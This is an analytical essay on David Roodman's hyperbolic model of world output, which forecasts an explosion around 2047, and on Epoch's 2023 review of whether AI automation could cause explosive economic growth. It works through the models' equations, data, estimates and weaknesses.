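# David Roodman's hyperbolic growth forecast and Epoch's 2023 review of explosive growth from AI

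## What the Epoch review asks and where Roodman's forecast enters

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It now grows by about 3% a year. For most of history it grew by well under 1%, and the Industrial Revolution raised the rate roughly tenfold. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about whether AI could raise it by a similar factor again.

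In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to 12,000 years of estimated gross world product (GWP). The model projected that output would become infinite around 2047. Roodman based the forecast only on this historical record and did not account for any particular technology. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, asked whether AI that can do much of the work people now do would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than rich countries grow today.

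Epoch's review defines growth as explosive in any year in which GWP exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level, or roughly 30% annual growth. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound does not count. If a disaster cut GWP from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 90 within a year, that 50% growth would not be explosive. The definition also requires statistical agencies to measure output at least as well as those in rich countries do now. It sets no minimum duration.

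### Exponential, hyperbolic and explosive growth

An economy grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same whatever its size, so its doubling time is fixed. Output doubles about every 23 years at 3% annual growth, and about every 2.6 years at 30%.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate itself rises as a power of the economy's size. With Y for output and a for some positive constant,

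$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{B}.$$

If B is zero, the right-hand side is constant and growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose one economy grows exponentially and another grows hyperbolically, and both start with an output of 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time. In the hyperbolic economy, B equals 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

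| Output | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 32 | 500 | 193.75 |

The hyperbolic doublings take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and so on. These times never add up to more than 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 200, and the equation gives infinite output at that date. A smaller B only delays this, to about year 341 at B = 0.5. Roodman calls such growth superexponential. Real output cannot become infinite, so the equation has to stop describing the economy at some point before that date.

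"Hyperbolic" describes how the growth rate changes, while "explosive" describes how high it is, so an economy can have one kind of growth without the other. An economy on a hyperbolic path can grow at a tiny fraction of 1% a year for thousands of years. An economy that grew forever at a constant rate slightly above 30% a year would be growing explosively, but its growth would be exponential.

### Three arguments for, nine against

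Only the first of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth implies hyperbolic growth. It comes from growth theory. An economy could use its output to buy more AI workers, which it can't do with human workers. Once it can expand every main input this way, growth accelerates in standard models of research-driven growth.

The second argument uses a textbook model with no technological progress. Epoch lets investment buy AI workers as well as machines, and calculates how cheap an AI worker must be for output to grow by 30% a year. This growth is exponential, though very fast. If the economy saves a fifth of its income, the threshold is about 15,000 dollars per worker. Epoch estimates that an AI worker actually costs about the same, based on the price of a current data-centre chip and a best guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The model therefore only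 just reaches 30% growth. With a brain estimate ten times higher, Epoch considers explosive growth unlikely at current hardware prices, though it expects those prices to keep falling.

The third argument is that AI could cause a one-off jump in output. Suppose that AI cheaply does 90% of tasks, that people still do the other 10%, and that the human tasks limit total output. Even if AI's output is a rather poor substitute for human work, near the pessimistic end of published estimates, the review's formula gives a hundredfold rise in output. Spread evenly, that rise exceeds 30% a year only if it takes less than about 18 years. The review considers this argument less robust than the other two.

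Most of the review deals with nine objections. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance that each would block explosive growth, using a fixed verbal scale. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, "unlikely" means 10% to 33%, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | unlikely |
| Other inputs, such as land or energy, run short | unlikely |
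| Automation proceeds slowly | unlikely |
| AI systems do not reliably do what people intend | unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | unlikely |
| Research turns out harder than expected | very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed growth up | very unlikely |
| Physical limits bind | very unlikely |

If the nine obstacles were independent, these bands would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth, even though each is improbable on its own. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are correlated, which raises that chance. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will find ways around many bottlenecks at once. If it turns out weaker, governments lose less by regulating it and firms have less reason to automate quickly. Several of the objections also assume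 that AI's output substitutes for human work even less well than most published estimates imply. This reasoning seems right to me, but they put no numbers on the correlations, so their final figure is a judgement.

### The verdict and the authors' later estimates

Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI capable of most or all tasks in the economy is developed this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they consider any probability under 20% unreasonably low. They also think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because predicting explosive growth means applying growth models to conditions in which no one has seen them work.

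Their introduction makes a different claim in similar words, that the odds of widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by the end of the century are about even. This is a joint probability, so it also depends on the chance of getting such AI at all. The two claims are compatible only if that chance is high. If the conditional probability is at most 66%, joint odds of 50% require at least a 76% chance of the necessary AI this century. If the conditional probability is 50%, the AI has to be certain. They don't argue for a figure that high in the review and refer readers to other work for it, so their arguments bear on the conditional estimate. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary for the web, gives the odds as "slightly better than even" without making clear which of the two claims this is.

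The paper came out in September 2023, and Erdil and Besiroglu revised it in July 2024. In the earlier version they called explosive growth plausible both with and without the condition. In the revision they moved the unconditional view into a footnote but kept the 20% floor and the central estimate. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the work. It employed Roodman in 2020 and published the 2021 report by Tom Davidson that the review sets out to build on. Davidson also commented on the draft. The review therefore comes from the same circle of researchers as the earlier work, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they have become more partial to explosive growth than economists seem to be.

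Both authors have since given further estimates, which concern three different events. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. Full automation means that AI can do all the work people do. Explosive growth is measured in GWP statistics and could come long after either of the others, or never.

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, discussed the first two with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, though Erdil's own phrase was 10–20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Neither figure is an estimate of the probability of 30% growth.

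The expected date of full automation has changed. In a 2025 interview with Patel, when Erdil and Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. If full automation also includes physical work, Erdil's estimate has come forward by more than the five years that the dates suggest. Both thought at the time that an intelligence explosion was implausible but were convinced that explosive growth was coming.

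Besiroglu has been more confident about explosive growth itself than the review. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu put the chance at about three-quarters given AI that can replace most workers, and at close to 80% without any condition. The first figure is already above the top of the "about as likely as not" band. The unconditional figure could be higher only if explosive growth were even likelier without such AI, so both are best read as round figures.

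The economists Moll and Imas separate the three events more sharply in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their view is compatible with explosive growth later in the century, the period the review covers.

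### Roodman's place in the review

Roodman's name appears once in the body of the review, in a table of things that the growth theory gets right about history. The table cites him and the researcher Ben Garfinkel on how well models of gradual acceleration fit data on the distant past. Erdil and Besiroglu do not run, re-estimate or test Roodman's model, and their argument does not use his 2047 date. Besiroglu nonetheless thinks highly of Roodman's paper, which he recommended on Hear This Idea as an absolute favourite among empirical studies of growth.

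Erdil and Besiroglu also use the long-run record in places where they don't name Roodman, most importantly to defend the growth theory. They take the theory's predictions about AI seriously partly because it can explain both why growth sped up over most of history and why it stopped speeding up in the twentieth century. They also use the record to estimate how often new limits on growth appear, and when discussing regulation, they cite AI's potential to restore the old pattern of accelerating growth as a reason for governments to allow it. The same idea is central to the web summary, where Epoch AI describes the strongest argument for explosive growth as the return of a hyperbolic cycle "that arguably held for most of human history".

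Erdil and Besiroglu's use of the historical record is less secure when they answer the objection that people will always want some things from other people. They reply that such preferences did not stop GWP from rising by probably three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since the Industrial Revolution, much of it through automation. That figure looks too high. Growth of 3% every year since 1770 would have multiplied output by less than 2,000, and growth was slower for much of that time. The reply still works with a smaller figure, but it is less impressive.

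Roodman's forecast depends entirely on the historical record, but the review's case would still hold without much of it. Erdil and Besiroglu write that they would find the basic argument from growth theory persuasive even if the theory explained the past poorly, and their second and third arguments use no long-run data.

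## Roodman's model of world output and its forecast of explosion around 2047

Most forecasts of long-run growth start from present conditions. Population growth is slowing, and income per person in the United States has risen by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, so world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, called this the inside view. He compared it with an outside view, which is based on how growth has changed in the past as the world economy got bigger and leaves out the details of the present. He thought disagreement between the two could be informative, but not that the outside view should automatically prevail.

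Citations to Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, refer to the same paper. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but the text is dated 15 June 2020 and the data end in 2019.

### The data

The series starts in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion at 1990 prices. That is 4 million people times $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence income. The series ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The version Roodman prefers has only 36 data points, eight from 1950 or later. The first two points are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart.

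Most of the early figures are in effect population estimates. Maddison supplies world income per person for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. For other dates before 1500, Roodman assumed income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, his figure for income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague. To allow for errors in the ancient figures, he gave the oldest points about a third the weight of modern ones.

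### The equation and the growth rates it implies

The core of the model is the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, rearranged to give the yearly change in output y, with s for the constant:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}.$$

Roodman calls B the scale effect. At B = 0.55, an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. The solution is

$$y(t) = \left[sB\,(t_c - t)\right]^{-1/B},$$

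where t_c is the date at which output becomes infinite. Putting this back into the equation gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B} = \frac{1}{B\,(t_c - t)}.$$

The constant s has dropped out, so the growth rate depends only on B and the number of years left before the explosion. With B = 0.55 and an explosion date of 2047, growth would be about 6.5% in 2019, about 8% in 2025 and 30% around 2041. In Roodman's data, GWP grew by 2.9% between 2018 and 2019. This simplified calculation omits the shocks and depreciation in the full model.

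The next table compares the same simplified curve with average annual growth in his data.

| Period | Growth in the data | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.24% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.50% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1950–1990 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
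| 1990–2019 | 3.5% | 4.6% |

Growth rose several hundredfold over this record, so it is impressive that a formula with only two numbers in it stays within a factor of about four of the data throughout. But in the last row, growth fell in the data while it nearly doubled on the curve.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to about 2,000 years of world population estimates and found that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve was a serious fit, though, and it tracked world population fairly well until about 1993, then failed badly.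 Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that on von Foerster's curve population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

Population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year and has since halved as people chose to have fewer children. Yet population stayed close to the curve for about 25 years after that peak. A hyperbolic curve can therefore fit the level of a series well for decades after the underlying process has changed, which is a reason to look at growth rates as well as levels when judging the fit to GWP.

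In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the population record back a million years and, using data up to 1960, estimated B at 1.22. Roodman switched from population to GWP because he considers output a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate, as he explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the work. Output growth has also slowed less than population growth.

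### Adding chance to the model

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions have pushed the economy off any smooth path, and their effects last. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, the economy is larger from then on, and in this model a larger economy grows faster. The full model therefore adds depreciation and random shocks:

$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW.$$

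Here δ is the rate at which productive capacity wears away (a negative number), dW is a random shock at each instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. But B now controls both the acceleration and how the shocks scale with GWP, so the model may give a wrong estimate of how random history was.

The equation can be solved by replacing output, Y, with a variable X, defined as Y to the power −B. X shrinks as output grows and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls at a constant rate. Adding them makes X follow a process that William Feller solved in 1951 and that is used in finance as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model. Feller's solution gives the exact probability distribution of GWP at any later date, given its current level.

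Roodman's model runs in continuous time, so the same four parameters (s, B, δ and σ) give a distribution for GWP after nine years or after 5,000. This suits a record with very uneven gaps between data points. Kremer's regression attached one error term to each interval, whatever its length. That is inconsistent, because two consecutive five-year steps do not add up to the regression's ten-year step.

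Roodman fitted the model by maximum likelihood, searching for the parameters that make the whole series most probable. The equation gives the probability density of each observed GWP given the previous one. He also tested the method on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for Kremer's method. This test was bound to favour his method because the simulated histories came from his own model, but it shows that his method is much more precise than Kremer's if the model is right.

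### The estimates

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from GWP in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The model's probability that no explosion ever occurs is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

The 2047 date follows almost directly from the change of variable. With the fitted parameters, X was about 0.00206 in 2019 and should fall by about 0.000072 a year on average, so it reaches zero after about 28 years. This calculation uses the level of GWP in 2019 but not its growth rate. At that level, the fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate. The forecast therefore assumes that growth immediately returns to its long-run pattern instead of continuing as it has in recent decades.

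With these parameters, the equation has only two possible outcomes, explosion or decay towards zero. The economy would avoid an explosion only if shocks shrank it from $73.6 trillion to the point where depreciation outweighed reinvestment, which is estimated, very imprecisely, at around $69 million. Steady growth of 3% a year forever is not a possible outcome of the equation, so the 10⁻⁶⁹ probability of avoiding an explosion doesn't measure how likely such growth is.

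Roodman notes that his simulations account for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the estimated parameters, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. The ±16 years also leaves out that possibility, because it measures how precisely the data determine the median within the model. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that growth has permanently stopped following this equation should put the chance of no explosion near 10%, whatever probability the fitted model gives.

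A statistical test also decisively rejects exponential growth in favour of the hyperbolic model. But the exponential model in that test has the same underlying growth rate for 12,000 years, which nobody believes. Growth could still have accelerated for a long time and then stopped accelerating.

### Other series and starting dates

Roodman re-estimated the model on several variants of the GWP data and on three other series.

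| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one point per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with annual data after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, older figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series, older figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
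| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's GWP estimates, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| GDP per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 |

Errors in the ancient figures have a limited effect on the forecast date. Scaling the figures up or down, by a factor of almost three for the oldest, moves the date by only a few years. This doesn't test what happens if the figures are too high in some periods and too low in others.

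The treatment of recent data matters more. Using every year after 1950 instead of every tenth year delays the predicted explosion by 26 years. Roodman prefers the sparser data because annual figures include business cycles, in which slow years follow fast ones, and this could bias B downwards. This worry is reasonable, but annual data would also lower B if growth had stopped accelerating in the modern period, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. Roodman describes his preference for the 2047 specification as mild.

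The two series that stop in 2000 are perhaps the most informative rows. With data up to that year, the preferred method would have given a median explosion date of 2031. Another nineteen years of data moved the median 16 years later, to 2047, so the forecast date receded almost as fast as time passed. With the economist Brad De Long's estimates, which fill in ancient incomes differently, the median was 2022, which has now passed.

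When the data start a million years ago and are annual after 1950, the fitted model gives a 98% chance that an economy the size of humanity's at that starting date would never take off. Either our ancestors were very lucky or the model leaves out something substantial, which Roodman thinks is surely true. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because the older numbers are so conjectural and partly because language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, probably changed how ideas spread.

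The results for income per person are poor. When Roodman starts the fitted models in 10,000 BCE, the median simulated path explodes before 6600 BCE for both the world and France. He had warned that an equation with one variable suits these series less well, since people reinvest output, not output per person. Even so, the model's success is limited to total output and population.

### Predicting each point from the ones before it

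In the preferred version, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. This match gives the model only limited support, because Roodman fitted it to the same data and the simulated histories vary widely. In a smaller batch of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE while others had not exploded by 5000 CE.

In a harder test, Roodman took each date from 1600 onwards, fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths from the previous data point, and recorded the percentile at which the actual figure fell among them. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no link between one and the next.

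GWP in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the paths the model projected from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier acceleration. From 1990 onwards, four results in a row were low because growth was slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

If shocks are independent, the chance that three given points in a row all land above the 90th percentile is one in a thousand. The chance of such a run anywhere among 14 points, which allows for the pattern being spotted after the fact, is still only about 1%. The errors of the preferred fit to the whole series are also correlated over time in a formal test (p = 0.007).

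This is strong evidence against one unbroken process with fixed parameters. The nineteenth century looks like a break, and so does the recent period, in the opposite direction. A single curve can still pass near all the points because the two deviations partly cancel in the level of GWP, but they do not cancel in a forecast. The 2047 date depends on growth returning to the long-run curve, and the four most recent results fall below it. Roodman takes the pattern as evidence that the model can't fully accommodate events as large and sudden as the industrial revolution, and counts it as a virtue that the model can be used to measure its own shortcomings.

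### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the economy is approaching conditions in which something the model leaves out starts to matter, and he does not expect output to become infinite. One such omission may be the time innovations take to spread. In the equation, they arrive in infinitely small steps and reach the whole world instantly. That simplification might be harmless at 1% growth a year but not at 1% an hour. Output could still become "stupendously big", in his words, but delays would keep it finite.

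Roodman considers AI the most plausible source of such a boom. Computers perform basic operations about a million times faster than brains, and researchers are getting better at making them do what brains do. A future statistical agency might count the welfare of artificial minds in GWP. The link to AI is Roodman's own judgement and is not part of the forecast.

The same instability could also lead to collapse. To show how, Roodman built a second model without random shocks, in which output depends on technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources. In the basic version, resources stay fixed and the economy barely changes for a long time before exploding around 1800. But when he lowered the starting stocks of technology, capital and skills from 0.03117 to 0.03107, the economy never took off.

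Roodman then let natural resources renew themselves at 0.1% a year while production used them up. The slow build-up of resources brought takeoff about 1,000 years earlier. But as output soared, it consumed resources much faster than they could recover. The stock plunged, and output fell to zero with it. So a model with accelerating growth does not have to predict infinite output, and the simpler equation's impossible prediction is not enough to dismiss the whole class of models.

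The simulation does not estimate the probability of collapse. Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration, and the simulated people keep investing in the same proportions as their resources disappear. Real societies might switch to other energy sources or protect what was left. He therefore treats the boom and the crash as directions in which the economy could diverge from steady growth, not as forecasts of how far it would go.

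## The review's growth theory: why acceleration stopped and how AI could restart it

Roodman's equation describes how growth accelerates but doesn't explain why. Erdil and Besiroglu explain the acceleration with semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, growth comes from research, and ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, so steady growth needs a growing number of researchers.

### The feedback loop and the demographic transition

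Any number of people can use the same idea at once. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu said that a hundred people need a hundred computers but can all share the chain rule from calculus. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines should produce about twice as much, because they can copy every existing farm and workshop. They also have more ideas, so output more than doubles.

For most of history, more output, mainly food, supported more people. More people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Each round raised output by a larger percentage than the one before, so growth accelerated.

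The demographic transition broke the first link, from output to population. Once richer societies stopped having more children, extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that can replace workers would restore the link, because extra output could again add workers, including researchers. The AI would only have to match human workers. Besiroglu pointed out that the argument isn't specific to AI, since a machine for duplicating people would have the same effect.

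Erdil and Besiroglu think the theory explains three historical facts. The first is that growth accelerated in the past. The second is that this acceleration ended in the twentieth century, as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving finds that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The third is that the highest long-run growth rate, about 3% a year, is of the same order as the highest rate of population growth.

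The derivation of this ceiling contains a mistake. The review puts steady output growth at about 1.5 times population growth, but its formulas have output and machines growing at different steady rates, which is impossible in the model. With the same parameters, the correct multiple is about 2.4. With the lower estimate of returns to research that the review uses elsewhere, it is about 1.5. Today GWP grows by about 3% a year and population by about 1%, a ratio of about 3, which is higher than either multiple. This is consistent with the theory because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, but that makes the ceiling a fairly loose prediction.

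### The condition for accelerating growth

The model has two equations. Output Y depends on productivity A, which stands for the stock of ideas, and on K, which stands for every other input that investment can expand:

$$Y = A K^{d}.$$

The exponent d is the returns to scale on those inputs. If d equals 1, doubling them doubles output. Productivity follows a law for research:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}.$$

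Here I is research input, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling research input immediately doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, some of the extra input is wasted. The ratio λ/φ is the returns to research, r. A sustained 1% rise in research input eventually raises productivity by r%.

Suppose an economy increases both K and research input by 10% a year. Productivity eventually grows by r times 10% a year, and the growth in K adds another d times 10% to output growth. If r + d = 1, output also grows by 10%, which is just enough to keep the inputs growing at that rate. If r + d > 1, output grows faster than the inputs did, reinvestment makes the inputs grow faster too, and growth becomes hyperbolic. If r + d < 1, growth fades unless something from outside, such as a rising population,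 sustains it.

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy, so d only has to exceed 0.68. The copying argument suggests d is 1 if investment can expand every physical input. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that estimates of d for the US economy are close to 1 or slightly lower.

The same condition can explain why growth stopped accelerating. The review's calculations give labour a weight of 0.7 in production and machines a weight of 0.3. If investment can expand only machines, d is about 0.3 and r + d is 0.62, so growth depends on a rising population. If AI can do all the work, investment can expand labour too, so d rises to about 1 and r + d to 1.32.

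In the review's theory, growth has stopped accelerating because investment can no longer expand labour, and growth won't explode until AI or something else changes that. This is the main difference from Roodman's forecast, in which growth explodes whether or not AI arrives and the slow growth since 1990 is a run of bad luck.

In their main text, Erdil and Besiroglu state the strength of the acceleration loosely, writing that dY/dt rises with Y to the power of the returns to scale. Their appendix derives a different exponent, 2 − 1/D, where D is the returns to scale on all inputs, including ideas. Both exponents exceed 1 when D does, so growth accelerates in either case, but by different amounts. If D is 2, the main text implies that the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, while the appendix implies that output has to quadruple.

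The 2 − 1/D result assumes that ideas accumulate as easily as machines. When the appendix allows for ideas getting harder to find but keeps them in fixed proportion to machines, r has to exceed 0.5 to guarantee an explosion, and Bloom's estimate is below that. The weaker condition r + d > 1 comes from letting machines outgrow ideas, which they can do because ideas multiply the output of everything else.

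### How quickly growth would accelerate

With research included, the growth rate eventually rises with output to the power

$$\frac{r+d-1}{1/\phi+d}.$$

Neither paper compares this exponent with Roodman's, but their formulas allow the comparison. With d = 1, r = 0.32 and λ = 1, the exponent is 0.24, against Roodman's 0.55. For growth to become ten times faster, output has to rise about 13,000-fold in the review's model and about 66-fold in Roodman's. In the review's model, machines and AI workers multiply in proportion to productivity, so growth ten times faster requires productivity ten times higher. Because ideas get harder to find, reaching that productivity requires a much larger economy.

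To match Roodman's exponent, r would have to be about 1.2, nearly four times Bloom's estimate. With modern estimates, then, the theory explains why growth accelerated in the past, but not as steeply as Roodman found. The review doesn't fit the theory to the ancient data.

The result is also very sensitive to d.

| Returns to scale, d | Power of output with which the growth rate rises | Rise in output needed for growth ten times faster |
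|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 13,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 350,000-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 billion-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 10⁵¹-fold |

All four rows meet the condition r + d > 1. The 0.68 threshold is therefore the point above which growth accelerates at all, and if d were even modestly below 1, the acceleration would be too weak to matter. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that most estimates of d are well above 0.68, but they have less room for error than it seems.

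These figures describe how growth would accelerate after automation. Automation could also raise the growth rate immediately, by letting investment expand the labour force, so the figures don't show when growth would reach 30%.

### Reaching 30% growth without acceleration

The review's second model holds technology constant and shows how large that immediate effect could be. Erdil and Besiroglu calibrate it to the US economy of 2019, with output of about $20 trillion a year, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. They assume that AI workers are as productive as the average US worker, and that the economy puts 70% of its investment into AI workers and 30% into machines, the split that gives the fastest growth.

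At the review's estimate of $15,000 per AI worker, each dollar invested in this mix yields about $1.50 of output a year. An economy that saves 20% of its output then reinvests 30 cents for every dollar of existing stock, so the stock grows by 30% a year and output grows with it.

Other models also predict a large effect on growth without automated research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude from several strands of the literature that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that Epoch's later simulation model, GATE, produces surges in growth more easily than expected.

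The $15,000 figure is the weakest part of the review's calculation. The model treats it as a one-off purchase price, but the underlying estimate spreads the cost of a chip and its electricity over three years of use, so $15,000 covers one AI worker for only one year. All three years would cost about $45,000 up front, and growth at the same savings rate would be about 14%.

The model also ignores depreciation, although chips need replacing every three years. The review concedes in a footnote that if 30% of the stock wore out each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output to grow by 30%. At a 20% savings rate, it wouldn't grow at all. To make up for both problems, AI workers would have to be about eight times cheaper than the corrected $45,000. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, as the review estimates, that would take about seven and a half years. The argument therefore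 depends on hardware that is cheaper than what existed in 2023, but not implausibly cheap.

The estimate covers the cost of computing but not of robots, and Erdil and Besiroglu say an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. Rapid investment could also push up the price of chips. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people employed in the United States.

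Limited human consumption could also hold back explosive growth. When a population doubles, the economy can double by making more of the same things. But if the extra workers are AIs and their consumption doesn't count towards GWP, the existing human population has to consume far more per person. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't speed up research. They reply that raising everyone to the living standards of their country's richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without new technology. So consumption has room to grow, provided resources allow it. They don't strongly endorse the model's conclusion, given how much it simplifies.

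### Does the theory rest on a knife edge?

FAI, a US think tank, criticised the review in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). It mainly targeted the AK model, a textbook model in which output is proportional to capital. Growth is steady in this model only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. FAI considers the forecast of explosive growth a trivial consequence of this sensitivity to the exponent.

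I think the knife-edge objection is backwards, because steady growth requires r + d to equal exactly 1, while acceleration happens at any value above 1. The review's central value is 1.32, well above that threshold. The objection is stronger when applied to the speed of the acceleration, which falls steeply as d drops below 1, even while r + d is still well above 1.

FAI also expects that, without a major technological breakthrough, returns to research will fall towards zero. That would end the acceleration but not necessarily fast growth. If r were zero and d were 1, the economy would still grow steadily, at a rate that depends on the savings rate and the price of AI workers. Ruling out 30% growth also requires d to be below 1 or AI workers to stay expensive. FAI's example of Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants keeps the value of an extra worker low, doesn't settle the value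 of d, because d measures what happens when workers and machines multiply together and the example only involves adding workers.

### How good is the estimate of returns to research?

The theory's figure of 0.32 is less well supported. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to measure returns to research. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research input, which is roughly how Bloom and his colleagues got their figure. The paper recommends this method only for rough estimates. It works best when both quantities grow exponentially, and it can mislead when λ is small.

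The data are a problem too. Productivity growth is the output growth left after accounting for labour, capital and education, so it depends on how statisticians measure all of these. One study estimated that China's productivity grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another dataset implies growth near zero. Research input is no easier to measure. Bloom's team wanted to study the falling price of light, but could not measure all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. Erdil and colleagues report that models based on research input often do not predict progress significantly better than a model in which research effort has no effect.

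That makes 0.32 an unreliable basis for calculating how fast growth would accelerate, though it doesn't mean research is useless. With d and λ equal to 1 and r at 0.32, output must increase 13,000-fold for growth to become ten times faster. Halving r to 0.16 raises the required increase to about 18 million-fold.

The error could also go the other way. Besiroglu said on Hear This Idea that his team's estimate of r for the chess program Stockfish was only slightly below 1, and that software research may matter more in an economy full of AI. If r were close to 1 for the whole economy, a little over a hundredfold rise in output would be enough. Trammell defended the research law on Epoch's podcast, Epoch After Hours, as a reasonable simplification that could be wrong in either direction.

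Bloom's figure also comes from an economy with fairly steady growth, whereas the forecast is about one whose growth is accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns to research outside steady growth as work still to be done.

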